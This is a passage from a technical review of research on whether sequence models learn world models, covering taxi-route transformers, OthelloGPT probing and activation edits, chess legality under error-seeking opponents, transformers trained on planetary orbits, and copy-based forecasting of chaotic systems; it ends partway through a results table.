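Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk model's failures to overlap between its representations of intersections. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so activity for one partly activates others. Intersections with the same exits have similar representations, so most mix-ups still produce a legal next turn. Errors are more likely when the signal for the true location is weak, especially late in a ride when the destination is still far away. States with at least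 60 turns taken and 20 remaining made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the routes used to draw the map, where they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

This offers another interpretation of the compression test. Among 146 pairs of histories, the model's activations identified the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination from the nearest distance band to the farthest, the compression score dropped from 98% to 17%.

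Localisation errors could also explain why the reconstructed map looked worse than the control. A mislabelled turn in the control leaves the rest of the route intact. But if a model mistakes one intersection for another, its later turns may follow streets from the wrong place, and the algorithm then has to add a nonexistent street to reach that place.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, compression rose from 52% to 69% and success under adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports their explanation, but both scores remained well below 100%, so localisation may not be the only problem. The original claim that the models were "very far" from the true map is too strong, at least as a description of what the random-walk model stores. But that model still has not recovered the automaton by the 2024 paper's behavioural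 definition, because a model that loses its place gives wrong directions whatever map it contains.

The 2024 model had also gone through the random-walk data only once, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that performance had not converged by then. After six passes, an ordinary next-token transformer scored 65% on compression and completed 85% of routes when random detours were introduced at three quarters of its turns. Training the network to also predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 71% and 95%. Its reconstructed map had few false streets, and most of them were local.

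## Legal moves in chess and Othello

The two Othello transformers that Vafa and colleagues tested come from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). That paper claims that a network trained only on lists of moves builds an internal copy of the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc placed must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A player who has no such move passes. A short program can store the 64 squares, apply these rules and list the legal moves without error.

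The network, usually called OthelloGPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its input is a list of the squares played, such as C5, which doesn't indicate which squares are adjacent, which discs changed colour or when a player passed. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the other on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings.

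### Reading the board

The researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training probes on its activations while keeping its weights fixed. Every layer produces 512 activations after each move. For each square, a probe turns these into the probabilities that the square is black, white or empty. The researchers knew the true board, so they could fit the probe's weights to 80% of the examples and test it on the rest.

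A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations. On the random-game model, it misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than 26.7% on a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer cut the error to 1.7% on the random-game model, but only to 25.4% on the network with random weights. On the championship model, the hidden-layer probe's lowest error was 9.4%.

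A probe with a hidden layer can do some computing, so the probe itself might have worked out the board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by using a linear probe to find whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probe got up to 99.6% of squares right. Earlier linear probes had failed to find the discs' colours because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. This is an exclusive-or of two facts, which a weighted sum cannot express.

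Many discs never change colour, so a probe could score fairly well without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a baseline that never flips a disc. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the models learned similar board features.

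### Editing the board

A probe can read a quantity that a network does not use, as happened with one of the language models tested on hidden Markov sources. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Let x be the activations after the latest move, p the probe and B′ the current board with one disc changed. They repeatedly applied the step

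x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where L is the probe's cross-entropy loss when the correct answer is B′, and α sets the step size. Each step moves the activations closer to a point at which the probe reads B′. They edited several layers in succession, because later layers would otherwise still draw on the old board.

If B′ has N legal moves, the model's N most probable moves should be those N moves. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained such a board, so the model could not have looked up the answer in a stored list of games.

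Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing one left 0.02.

These edits are strong evidence that OthelloGPT's predictions depend on the board it stores, but the predictions may also depend on other things. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this becomes more common as the game goes on. A simpler rule may be enough by then, because few empty squares remain and a larger share of them are legal moves. But editing the stored board in the second half of the game still reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

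### A board made of local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network computes the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. Under one rule, if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

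Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found similar rules for choosing moves. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer reasonably well. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For moves outside the central squares, this cut the probability of the move to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons clearly affect the model's predictions, but the model can usually find the move without them.

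The bag of rules is Lin and colleagues' best guess, and they cannot rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm. A commenter on their post reasonably questions the contrast between rules and an algorithm, because a circuit that adds numbers in parallel also looks like unrelated local operations, yet it implements an algorithm. OthelloGPT has only eight layers to process up to 60 moves, so it needs some parallel method to compute the board, and the local rules could be that method.

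Fidelity depends on whether the rules together cover every position, and OthelloGPT's do not. *How High Is 0.6?* reports illegal top predictions in 34 of 58,992 positions. The rate was higher just after a pass, at 1.33%, presumably because the move list does not mark passes. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rose to an average of 7.1% by move 58. These errors occurred in ordinary random games, without anyone searching for them.

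### An opponent that looks for errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such errors in chess. They call a model sound if it never predicts an illegal move after a legal game. Let W(s) be the set of legal continuations of a game s, and m(s) the model's prediction, here its most probable continuation. The model is sound if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every unfinished legal game s. This definition needs no probability threshold, unlike the tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It also doesn't require the model to capture every legal move, which in general no learner can be sure of doing from examples alone.

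The study covers 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three of the six training sets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

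Balogh and Jelasity trained four models on each set. One learned to predict the next token, which is usually the square a piece leaves or the square it goes to. Another learned to give equal probability to all legal next tokens. The other two had the same objectives but were trained together with a board probe, whose errors added to the loss.

Each test began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's training data. The model then played Black, while White chose among the legal moves by one of five strategies:

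- the move the model itself considers most probable
- a random move
- the move the model considers least probable, as in the adversarial detours for taxi routes
- the move that makes the board probe's error largest
- the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply

The last strategy is the error-seeking one. The model failed if it replied with an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over.

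The next-token model trained on 10 million random games failed in 17.2% of games when White played the model's preferred moves, and in 97.2% when White sought errors. Failures from illegal moves rose from 6.0% to 44.5% of games, about a sevenfold increase, and those from false endings rose from 9.2% to 50.2%. The remaining failures, about two percentage points in each case, fell into neither category.

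The table gives results for the six next-token models, in per cent. The error-seeking column uses a variant in which White maximises the total probability of all illegal replies instead of the probability of the most likely one.

| Training games | Legal predictions on new games | Failed: White plays model's preferred moves | Failed: White plays at random | Failed: White seeks errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
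| Random, 500,000 | 96.3 | 41.9 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1 | 40.8 | 85.4 | 99.9 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.9 | 17.2 | 67.3 | 99.4 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.4 | 51.3 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.8 | 19.0 | 14.9 | 64.4 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.9 | 28.7 | 10.7 | 48.1 |

The Lichess model failed in about 39% of games under the original error-seeking strategy, but it had the advantage of familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced these with random legal moves, its failure rate against the error-seeking opponent rose to 66.7% after 10 moves by each player, 78.5% after 20 and 86.4% after 30. This advantage may explain why the 39% result looks like an exception to the pattern in Manhattan and Othello, where models trained on random sequences recovered more of the structure. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on strong play steer the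 game back towards familiar positions, which hides gaps in their knowledge of the rules. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking the board, includes a test set of random legal games to check for such gaps.

Most of the Lichess model's 28.7% comes from false predictions that the game was over, which ended 21.2% of the games. Only 3.0% ended in an illegal move. About 70% of the Lichess training games stop early, usually because a player resigns, so an early ending may be a reasonable prediction of what people do, even though it breaks the study's definition of soundness. The Stockfish and random games always end according to the rules, so false endings by models trained on them are errors.

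Training on all legal moves at once helped models last longer. With 10 million random games, it lengthened the average game against the error-seeking opponent from 51.5 moves to 81.4, although 99.2% of games still ended in failure. Many of these models broke down as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Like the transformers' errors on longer parity inputs, these late failures may be due more to text positions not seen in training than to errors in what the models learned about chess. Another 24 models built on LLaMA, a different transformer architecture, were generally less sound, so the failures are not limited to one design.

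### Does the chess board drive the prediction?

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their models the board read by the probe has no causal role in predicting moves. They give several reasons:

- Choosing moves to mislead the probe was a poor way to cause failures. On the model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54.1% of games, less often than random play, even though it did increase the probe's errors.
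- Training the probe together with this model raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost exactly 100%, but the error-seeking opponent still won 97.6% of games.
- When the probe-misleading strategy did produce an illegal move, only 14.4% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reported. The probe usually had enough of the board right to rule the move out. (The paper's text describes this ratio the other way round, but its argument depends on this reading.)
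- The changes to the final activations that would most reduce the probe's loss were almost perpendicular to those that would most reduce the prediction loss.

The second and third results show convincingly that a model can represent the board accurately and still choose an illegal move. The last result is weaker than it looks, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional activation space are also nearly perpendicular. All the probes read the final layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. In OthelloGPT, probes can read the board several layers earlier, and those are the layers where edits change the moves. Balogh and Jelasity made no such edits, so a board representation in the middle layers might still drive the predictions.

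### What one counterexample proves

A model is sound only if it replies legally in every legal game, so one illegal reply disproves soundness, but no number of legal replies can prove it. An illegal reply does not necessarily mean that the model has lost track of the board. A chess program with one mistake in its castling rule is unsound even if it tracks every piece perfectly. Many of the models' errors also involved specific rules. Among the most common were attempts to move a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check, and the models trained on random games had particular trouble with king moves. Such errors can come from tracking the board incorrectly or from applying an incomplete rule to a correctly tracked board.

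A high failure rate against an error-seeking opponent also doesn't measure how often errors occur in ordinary play. The model trained on 10 million random games made legal predictions 99.86% of the time on new games of the same kind. Random games in this dataset average 97 moves, so if errors were independent, about one game in eight would contain at least one. This ordinary error rate matters more to someone sampling typical games, but the 97% failure rate matters more for judging whether the model has learned the rules, because it shows that a legal path to an error exists from almost every opening tested.

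The positive and negative results on probes are compatible because they concern different properties. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed. OthelloGPT meets this definition to a close approximation, and the edits show that it uses the representation. Soundness also requires the model to derive legal moves correctly from the state in every reachable position. The edits were judged by average error over 1,000 positions, while the error-seeking opponent searches for the worst position. An average of 0.10 errors per edited board is low, but it does not rule out the rare failures that such an opponent exploits.

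## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Testing whether the next item is legal isn't useful for planetary orbits, because a planet in a given state has only one possible next position. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits and then examined how it learned new tasks about the same kind of data.

The generative process is Newton's law of gravity. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

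F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The masses, relative position and relative velocity make up the state, and together with this law they determine the whole future orbit. Decades before Newton, Johannes Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted positions very well, but they did not explain the ellipses or apply to other kinds of motion.

### Ten million solar systems

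Each of the 10 million training sequences describes a different simulated solar system, with one star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets. The sequence lists the positions of all the bodies at successive times, either a week or six months apart. The planets do not attract one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. Coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the sun). Vafa and colleagues divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next bins. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

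The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The table compares its mean squared error with those of two simple baselines.

| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position of the orbit | 7.53 × 10⁻² | 5.53 × 10⁻² | 1.39 × 10⁻¹ |
| Previous position | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.04 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ |

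The transformer's error is about 6,000 times smaller than the better baseline's at one step, and still about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

### Learning forces from a few examples

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. They used the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. For comparison, a nearest-neighbour rule given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted them well, estimating each force from the two labelled points with the most similar states.

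In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems and tested it on 1,000 more. They drew five random samples of 1,000 predictions and called each sample a galaxy. They then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the predictions in each galaxy.

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
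| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Apart from its sine term, the first formula makes the force grow with distance and shrink with the star's mass, the reverse of Newton's law. The second is practically constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass and the cosine of such a small number is almost exactly 1. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when run on the nearest-neighbour rule's predictions.

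Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits, so the formulas may differ because of the regression's search. The experiment shows that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but it is weak evidence that the network switches between several laws.

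Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly did poorly on a small version of the task. Each received 450 observations of an orbit, with the true force strength given for ten of them. The prompt did not label these numbers as forces.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of a planet's state. The inductive bias probe is a more general test, which examines what kind of function a model tends to learn from little data. It requires a proposed set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. When the number of states is finite, the procedure is as follows:

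1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 inputs, each marked with the label of its state.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

A model that learns in terms of the proposed states will give the same prediction to two inputs in the same state, and will often give different predictions to inputs in different states. This leads to two scores:

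- R-IB (inductive bias towards respecting state) = the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction
- D-IB (inductive bias towards distinguishing state) = the share of different-state pairs that get different predictions

Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line, and R, L and S mean step right, step left and stay. The inputs R and RRL take the agent to position 2, while RR and RSR take it to position 3. The table shows what an imperfect model might predict for these four inputs after training on each possible labelling of the two positions.

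| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | R | RRL | RR | RSR | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75, and D-IB is 4/16, or 0.25. A perfect model would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because two different states receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the uninformative cases are coin flips for R-IB and a constant prediction for D-IB, both scores here become 0.5. Neither score means much alone, since a constant prediction gets a perfect R-IB and coin flips get a perfect D-IB.

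Orbits have infinitely many states, so the orbit version used 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state. The researchers compared the network's predictions with those of a simple predictor that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. Pretraining on pairs of bodies with comparable masses gave nearly the same result. The force law recovered in that case was m₁/eʳ, which, like gravity, falls with distance.

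### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to agents on a line and to Othello, using five kinds of network trained on next-item prediction. The networks' top predictions were legal every time on the line and 99.2% to 99.9% of the time in Othello. The table gives the rescaled scores.

| Network | Line of 5, R-IB | Line of 5, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
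|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (RNN) | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

Scores were high on lines with few positions and fell as the number of positions grew. The transformer did worst on the line, which is consistent with its difficulties with other automata.

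The networks seem to have grouped states partly by their legal next moves. On a line of five, the three middle positions allow the same moves, and in Othello many different boards share the same legal moves. The researchers computed D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind of pair and 0.625 on the second, so it was more likely to merge boards that allow the same moves. Every network showed a gap in this direction on both tasks, though some gaps were small (0.626 against 0.710 for the transformer on the line, with standard errors of 0.037). When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to write out the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct.

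The claim that these networks do not use the board on new tasks is harder to support. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on three functions of the board. On one of these, which colour has more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for an untrained one. Pretraining clearly helped, yet it left the transformer's Othello R-IB almost unchanged (0.708 before, 0.703 after) and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624.

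The paper also reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, without their signs, between success on these tasks and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and concludes that models with better probe scores transfer better. Recomputing the correlations between this ratio and accuracy from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes but negative signs, so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio because its predictions are close to coin flips, with an R-IB of 0.228 and a D-IB of 0.990. The probe's Othello scores are therefore a doubtful guide to how useful a network will be on new tasks, and they cover only the first ten moves of the game.

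### Seven thousand unrelated bins

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit failure to design choices in the original experiment, beginning with the bins. The network represents each bin by an embedding, a vector that starts out random. Nothing in the input indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, so the network has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from the orbits.

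Liu and colleagues searched the original trained network's embeddings for the directions that best matched the true x and y coordinates, and found an R² of about 0.86 for each. The network had learned roughly where each bin lay, but neighbouring bins were badly jumbled. A circular orbit projected onto these directions appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

To find out what determines the quality of the map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, with one coordinate instead of two. For D training tokens and V bins, the results fitted

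1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Increasing the embedding size beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped. With 7,000 bins, 768-dimensional embeddings were no better than 32-dimensional ones, and sometimes worse. Extra dimensions give the network more capacity, but no information about which bins are neighbours. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped far more than enlarging the embeddings.

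More data also brought diminishing returns at large scale. The average bin occurs millions of times in the original training set of 20 billion tokens, so a lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation. Cross-entropy may also contribute, since it penalises a prediction that is one bin off as much as one that is a thousand bins off.

Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" because a network cannot compute the force without an accurate distance. The same network predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must locate planets much more precisely than the embeddings suggest. They also acknowledge that the map could be stored in a nonlinear form.

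### Continuous coordinates and noisy contexts

An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as numbers and train it on squared error. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to free-running generation, where small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this buildup by restricting each output to a fixed set of values.

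Their remedy was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training while leaving the target exact:

loss = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here rᵢ is the true position at step i, f is the network, εᵢ is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learns to predict the correct next position from slightly wrong earlier ones, as it must when it generates an orbit from its own predictions.

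They tested this on simulated elliptical orbits around a single fixed sun, giving the network 50 positions and letting it generate the next 50. A moderate noise level, σ = 0.1, worked best. When the noise level and the number of bins were each tuned, continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could lose to bins when data were plentiful, which would explain the original finding.

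### Long contexts and short contexts

Liu and colleagues then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. Under Newton's laws, two are enough when the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t)

The acceleration a(t) is the force per unit of the planet's mass. It points towards the sun and has size GM/r², where M is the sun's mass. Instead of computing this acceleration, a network could fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along it.

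Linear probes on the networks' activations gave the following approximate R² values. The ellipse quantities were the lengths of the two axes and a vector pointing to the planet's closest approach to the sun.

| Positions in context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

At intermediate lengths, the representations became steadily more elliptical as the context grew. Longer contexts also gave better predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise.

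The result for two positions is convincing but not very surprising. The acceleration is the only part of the equation that is not a weighted sum of the inputs, so a network restricted to two positions has to compute something equivalent to it. The restriction also depends on the simpler data, in which every orbit had the same star, with GM equal to 1. In the original data, the star's mass varied tenfold, so a network would need at least a third position to infer the strength of the pull.

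Probing a network also gives weaker evidence than editing its internal state, which is how researchers changed OthelloGPT's moves. Liu and colleagues made no such edits. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a network that keeps its last two inputs and accurately predicts the next position already contains a rough estimate of the force, however it made the prediction.

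### Is an ellipse a shortcut?

The lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the original transformer as relying on shortcuts. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues more generously that it had learned Kepler's laws, a valid theory of the same data. He compares the model to a person who catches a ball by extending its curved path without solving any equations. He thinks several theories can fit equally well when the only task is to predict orbits, and that more varied tasks would favour Newton's.

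Ellipse fitting is exactly right for every isolated planet and star, including systems the network has never seen. It counts as a shortcut for the law of gravity because it fails when a third heavy body disturbs the orbit or when something pushes the planet. It still captures far more than a shortcut based on the position of a star in a picture, and no test on isolated orbits could reveal its failures.

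*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes a flexible curve fitted to a planet's observed directions from a model built on a few orbital quantities, such as period and eccentricity. The orbital model derives what an observer sees from an underlying arrangement in space, so it can reasonably be called a theory, though a narrower one than Newton's.

Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in new networks with continuous coordinates. They examined only the embeddings of the original transformer, so the claim that it learned Kepler's laws remains a conjecture.

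### Is fine-tuning a fair test?

Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because people use large pretrained models as starting points for new tasks, and because a quantity that a probe can read may not affect what the model does. But a poor result after fine-tuning could have other causes.

The transformer may have lacked information about the planet's mass, m₁. The force depends on m₁, but the mass cancels out of the planet's equation of motion, so its orbit around a much heavier star gives almost no information about it. The researchers allowed for this by rescaling the force vectors and, in the larger experiment, by including two labelled points from each test system. Even so, the transformer had to infer the effect of the masses, which the nearest-neighbour rule received directly.

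The choice of coordinates also matters in the orbit version of the probe, because the new tasks were linear functions of masses, positions and velocities. A learner that described the same orbits perfectly by their ellipses could extrapolate badly from 100 examples, because those functions would be complicated in its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues count it as an advantage that their probe depends only on which states are equal, not on how a model represents them. This is true of finite states but not of the orbit version.

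Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested predictions of the force under conditions outside the pretraining range. Predictions from a linear probe on the unchanged network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 0.05. Full fine-tuning also made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the neurons that changed most.

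Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had exactly one solar mass. This is a fair objection to the test on our own solar system, but it does not explain the strange formulas, which came from an experiment on thousands of systems with varied stars. The comparison may also favour the probe. In their fluid experiments, they trained the probe on the wide range of conditions used in pretraining. If they did the same for orbits, the probe was trained on more varied examples than the fine-tuned network. The formula they extracted from the probe contains a 1/r² term plus a leftover term, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

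Their supernova simulations show that a fine-tuned model's success can mislead as much as its failure. The pretrained networks predicted these explosions badly, and linear probes found almost no trace of the internal energy, with errors of about 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, so the network learned something during fine-tuning that it had not learned in pretraining.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept both the 7,000 bins and next-token training. They trained transformers on 100,000 single-planet orbits. In some runs, the network also had to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Results varied widely across five runs, but this extra task lowered the average squared error of free-running forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU, so forecasts can evidently improve a lot without removing the bins.

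The networks still predicted forces poorly. After fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force was 0.337 for the plain network (1 means the directions match and 0 means they are perpendicular). The best variant, which used positions relative to the star and an extra objective about how the network's representation of a planet changes over time, reached 0.544, but in a single pretraining run. Christou and colleagues also found that adding an independent planet to a sequence disrupted the forecasts. The networks had trained on only one planet at a time, but the extra planet exerts no force on the first in these simulations, so it should have made no difference.

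## Forecasting chaotic systems

Unlike an isolated planet on its ellipse, a chaotic system never repeats itself exactly, and a small error in a forecast grows exponentially. If the error is δ(0) at the start, then after a time t it is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) × e^(λt)

The rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time. An error of one millionth of the system's range grows to the full range in about 14 Lyapunov times. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller delays this by only about 7 Lyapunov times.

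Even the exact equations of a chaotic system give wrong long-range forecasts if the starting point is slightly off, but they still produce the right kind of motion. The system's attractor is the set of states it keeps returning to. A faithful model reproduces the attractor's shape and the power spectrum, which shows how much of the motion occurs at each frequency. Researchers compare short-term accuracy to forecasting the weather and these long-run properties to the climate.

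Measuring errors point by point can favour the worse model. If a series has a variance of 1, a constant forecast at the mean has an average squared error of 1. A perfect simulation of the system has an average squared error of 2 once its trajectory has diverged completely from the true one, because the true and simulated values then vary independently around the mean.

Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, therefore use two separate measures of long-run behaviour. For the attractor, they divide the space of possible states into cells, with 30 intervals per variable. If pᵢ is the share of time that the true system spends in cell i, and qᵢ is the model's share, the attractor divergence is

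D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is the KL divergence again, applied to the places a system visits instead of the next item. The second measure is the Hellinger distance between the true power spectrum F and the model's spectrum G, each scaled to a total of 1:

H = √(1 − ∫ √(F(ω)G(ω)) dω)

The spectral measure is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra that do not overlap. Both measures are needed because shuffling a trajectory's points would distort its spectrum but leave D unchanged.

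### Copying from the context

Several groups have trained large networks on huge collections of time series, such as traffic, weather and electricity records. Given part of a new series as context, they forecast the rest without further training. Chronos, one of the best known of these networks, is built like a language model: it sorts values into bins and learns to predict the next bin by minimising cross-entropy, as the orbit transformer did.

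Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, start from the observation that Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems by copying from its context. They turned this strategy into a short algorithm that has no trained parameters:

1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Find the earlier stretch of D values that is closest to them.
3. Copy whatever followed that stretch. On reaching the end of the context, repeat the copied values.

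Suppose D is 2 and the context is 2, 5, 9, 6, 1, 4, 7, 3, 2, 6. The last two values are 2, 6, and the closest earlier pair is 2, 5. The algorithm copies the values that followed that pair, without modeling the process that produced them. Its forecast is 9, 6, 1, 4, 7, 3, 2, 6, which then repeats from 9.

Copying works because, in a deterministic system, the same state always leads to the same future, and similar states have similar futures for a while. A single value of one variable rarely identifies the state, since the variable can pass through that value both while rising and while falling. But a theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild conditions, enough successive values of one variable can identify the full state. So when two stretches of the series match closely, the system was in a similar state both times.

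A transformer has most of the parts it needs to do this. Circuits called induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, much like the path-star lookup, and several of them together could match a longer stretch. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that these heads explain why language models trained only on text can forecast time series at all. They base this on the similarity between the computations and did not trace such a circuit inside Chronos.

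The experiment compared parroting with large forecasting models on 135 chaotic systems. Each model received 512 points of context and forecast the next 300 points, or ten Lyapunov times. The table gives averages for parroting and four of the models.

| Method | Parameters | Accurate for (Lyapunov times) | Absolute error at 1 Lyapunov time | Attractor divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
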